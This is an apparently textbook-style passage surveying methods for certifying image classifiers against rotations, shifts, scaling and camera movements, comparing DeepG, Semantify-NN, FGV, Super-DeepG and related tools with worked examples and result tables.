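*Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepG, which bounds each pixel's brightness above and below by linear functions of the pose. The paper illustrates this with one pixel of a handwritten digit, for angles φ between 0 and π/4 radians (45 degrees).

1. DeepG computes the brightness at a few random angles. At 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians it is 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44.
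2. A linear program finds the line that stays below these points and is closest to them on average. The result is 1.07 − 0.9φ.
3. The line may rise above the curve between the samples, so DeepG searches for the largest violation. It finds 0.08, to within a tolerance of 0.02.
4. Lowering the line by 0.08 + 0.02 gives 0.97 − 0.9φ, which is a valid lower bound at every angle in the cell.

Step 3 is a branch-and-bound search over poses, so one cell search runs inside another. The inner search uses the centre bound and always splits the cell with the highest possible violation. It bounds slopes with interval arithmetic rather than sampling, which keeps the result sound. Like ReluVal, it never splits a cell along a coordinate where the slope keeps the same sign.

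The next table compares DeepG with pixel boxes that Balunović and colleagues computed by interval arithmetic. Both methods used the same cells and took about the same time. Each share is a fraction of the images that the network classifies correctly before they are transformed.

| Pictures | Allowed change | Proved with pixel boxes | Proved with DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Rotation by 30° | 7.1% | 87.8% |
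| Handwritten digits | Shift by 2 pixels in both directions | 0% | 77.0% |
| Handwritten digits | Rotation by 5°, scaling by 5%, contrast and brightness | 0% | 34.0% |
| Clothing | Scaling by 20% | 19.1% | 70.8% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Rotation by 10° | 28.4% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Rotation by 2° and shearing by 2% | 0% | 54.2% |

Much of the improvement comes from bounding the whole transformation at once. Balunović and colleagues also tried linear bounds on each separate addition and multiplication. With these, they proved 14% of images robust to shifts of up to a quarter of a pixel, compared with 90% with DeepG and none with intervals.

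DeepG's results also depended on how the network was trained. For shifts of up to 2 pixels, it proved only 12% of digits robust on an ordinarily trained network, but 77% on one trained with both shifted images and adversarial attacks. On a CIFAR-10 network with 312,000 neurons, it proved 91.1% of images robust to rotations of up to 2 degrees. Computing the pixel bounds took about 25 seconds per image, while bounding the network took almost 9 minutes.

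### Treating the rotation as part of the network

Mohapatra and colleagues put the transformation in front of the network as extra layers, in a program called Semantify-NN. The combined network takes the angle as its only input, so an ordinary verifier can bound it. This works well for colour and brightness. For example, changing a pixel x by a contrast factor c and a brightness b, then limiting the result to between 0 and 1, gives

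ReLU((1 + c)x + b) − ReLU((1 + c)x + b − 1),

which is one more ReLU layer. For changes in lightness on one CIFAR-10 network, Semantify-NN proved a range of 0.244 on average, and a grid search found the first errors at 0.263.

Rotation is harder because an original pixel affects a given rotated pixel only over a small range of angles, where its weight can rise from 0 to 1 and fall again. Straight lines bound such a spike loosely. Mohapatra and colleagues estimate that plain splitting would need about 40,000 cells, so they also split each cell "implicitly". The program computes every neuron's range separately for 100 small pieces of the cell, merges the 100 ranges, and uses the result to compute one set of linear bounds for the whole cell. This tightens the bounds without requiring a full set for every piece.

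On a digit network, the average angle proved safe was 0.6 degrees without splitting, 2.5 degrees with ten implicit pieces, and 46.2 degrees with half-degree cells of 100 pieces each. The grid search found errors at 51.4 degrees on average. On a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, the proofs reached only 10.7 degrees, compared with 30.8 for the grid search. These angles come from testing against one randomly chosen wrong class per image, which is easier to rule out than all of them.

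### Tighter bounds or smaller cells

A single line fits a curve poorly, so Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) use two lines on each side in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*. At each pose, the lower bound is the higher of the two lines below the curve, and the upper bound is the lower of the two lines above it. Their program fits one line to each half of the cell, requires both to hold at every sample, and then corrects them with the same kind of Lipschitz search that DeepG uses.

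Batten and colleagues first tested the bounds without splitting the range of poses into cells, on 50 digits with a limit of 30 minutes each. On a convolutional network, using two lines instead of one raised the share of digits proved robust from 20% to 48% for rotations of up to 10 degrees. On a fully connected network with six layers, they proved only 2% robust with two lines and none with one, for rotations of up to 15 degrees. They preferred tighter bounds to more cells because every new cell requires new pixel bounds and another run of the verifier.

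*Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) instead uses many cells and simple bounds. It returns to plain pixel boxes, but its program, FGV, computes them on a graphics processor. The positions and interpolation weights depend only on the pose, so FGV computes them once and reuses them for every image. FGV is fast enough to use during training, and training with it makes networks easier to verify with boxes.

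In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) combined DeepG's linear bounds with FGV's speed. Their tool, Super-DeepG, replaces the linear program with a formula. The best line must touch at least one sample, so the tool finds the best slope through each sample and keeps the best of these lines. It also replaces the step-by-step search for violations with a fine, even grid, which a graphics processor can handle in one pass.

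The table compares the programs on digits rotated by up to 30 degrees in either direction. The times come from different computers, and DeepG ran without a graphics processor.

| Program | Cells | Proved, of correctly classified images | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepG | 10 | 87.8% | 48 s |
| Batten and colleagues, one line on each side | 10 | 90.8% | 38 s |
| Batten and colleagues, two lines on each side | 10 | 92.9% | 28 s |
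| Super-DeepG | 10 | 87.8% | 0.13 s |
| Super-DeepG | 60 | 100% | 0.40 s |

With ten cells, the second line adds only about two percentage points. Batten and colleagues' single lines are the same kind as DeepG's, so another three points come from their more exact network verifier. Using 60 cells with single lines helps more than either change and takes less than half a second.

Smaller cells do not always make up for a loose bound. Cohen and colleagues tested FGV on rotations of up to 10 degrees, using a CIFAR-10 network trained with rotated images and adversarial attacks, but not with FGV. FGV proved 23% of all test images robust with a million cells, and still 23% with ten million. Super-DeepG proved 65% with 20 cells, in 1.9 seconds instead of 443. Smaller cells should eventually prove more images in exact arithmetic, so rounding may explain why FGV stopped improving. Its smallest cells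 were two millionths of a degree wide, and a rotation that small moves a pixel by less than one rounding step in 32-bit arithmetic.

Larger images are still difficult to verify. On a Tiny ImageNet network, Super-DeepG proved robustness to rotations of up to 5 degrees for 18% of images, using 500 cells and 3.7 seconds per image. FGV proved it for 10% before running out of memory.

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Super-DeepG needed 20 cells for the angle in the CIFAR-10 test. If two shifts and a scale also needed 20 each, there would be 160,000 cells, and at the same speed one image would take more than four hours. The share of images proved robust also falls quickly, to 34% in DeepG's results for four simultaneous changes, even though the changes were small. Randomized smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of an image, handles larger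 networks, but its guarantees hold only with high probability and may need up to 10,000 runs of the network per image.

### Moving the camera

Rotating a flat picture is a poor model of a camera that turns to the side, because perspective stretches one edge of the view. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, extend the method of Batten and colleagues to such changes. If the camera's focal length is f pixels and the camera turns by an angle ψ, a pixel at horizontal distance a from the centre takes its brightness from the original position

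f × tan(ψ + α), where tan α = a/f.

With f = 100 and a turn of 5 degrees, the centre pixel takes its value from a position 8.7 pixels away, while a pixel 50 pixels from the centre takes its value from a position 11.4 pixels farther out. The formula also gives the slope limits that the Lipschitz search needs.

For camera movements of up to 5 degrees, the method proved 61% of digit images safe when the camera rolled, 25% when it turned sideways and 5% when it tilted up or down. It proved no traffic sign images safe. For sideways turns, the share of digit images proved safe fell from 76% at 1 degree to 25% at 5 degrees and 0% at 10. Durand and colleagues also tested a pilot-assistance network that detects whether the runway is visible. They proved 16% of images safe for camera shifts of up to 10 centimetres, and 1% for rotations of up to 1 degree.

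They interpret these results as signs of vulnerable networks, but a missing proof is weaker evidence than a counterexample. The pixel bounds still include impossible pictures, and they get looser as the angle grows. Durand and colleagues say the usual remedy is to split the range, and the results for flat rotations suggest that this could help a great deal. The program must also fill in the parts of the view that lie outside the original picture. For turns of up to 2.5 degrees on CIFAR-10, it proved 34% of images robust with black filling and 42% when it repeated the edge pixels.

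Objects in a scene can also move separately. To handle this, in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) cut the picture into parts, bound each part's pixels under its own movement with DeepG's method, and layer the parts back together. For a simulated robot with two linked arms, two joint angles determine the whole picture. The verifier passes the bounds through the controller and the equations of motion, so it can follow the robot over several steps, as in the previous section, even though the controller's only input is images.

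All these methods rearrange the pixels of existing pictures, so they can't reproduce every movement in three dimensions. The formula for a turning camera holds for any scene as long as the camera stays in one place. If the camera moves, the formulas of Durand and colleagues require a flat object, such as a road sign or a runway, with nothing in front of it. In a street, nearby objects shift more than distant ones and uncover what was behind them. When a car turns, it shows a side that isn't in the original picture, and rotating, shifting or scaling that picture can't produce it.
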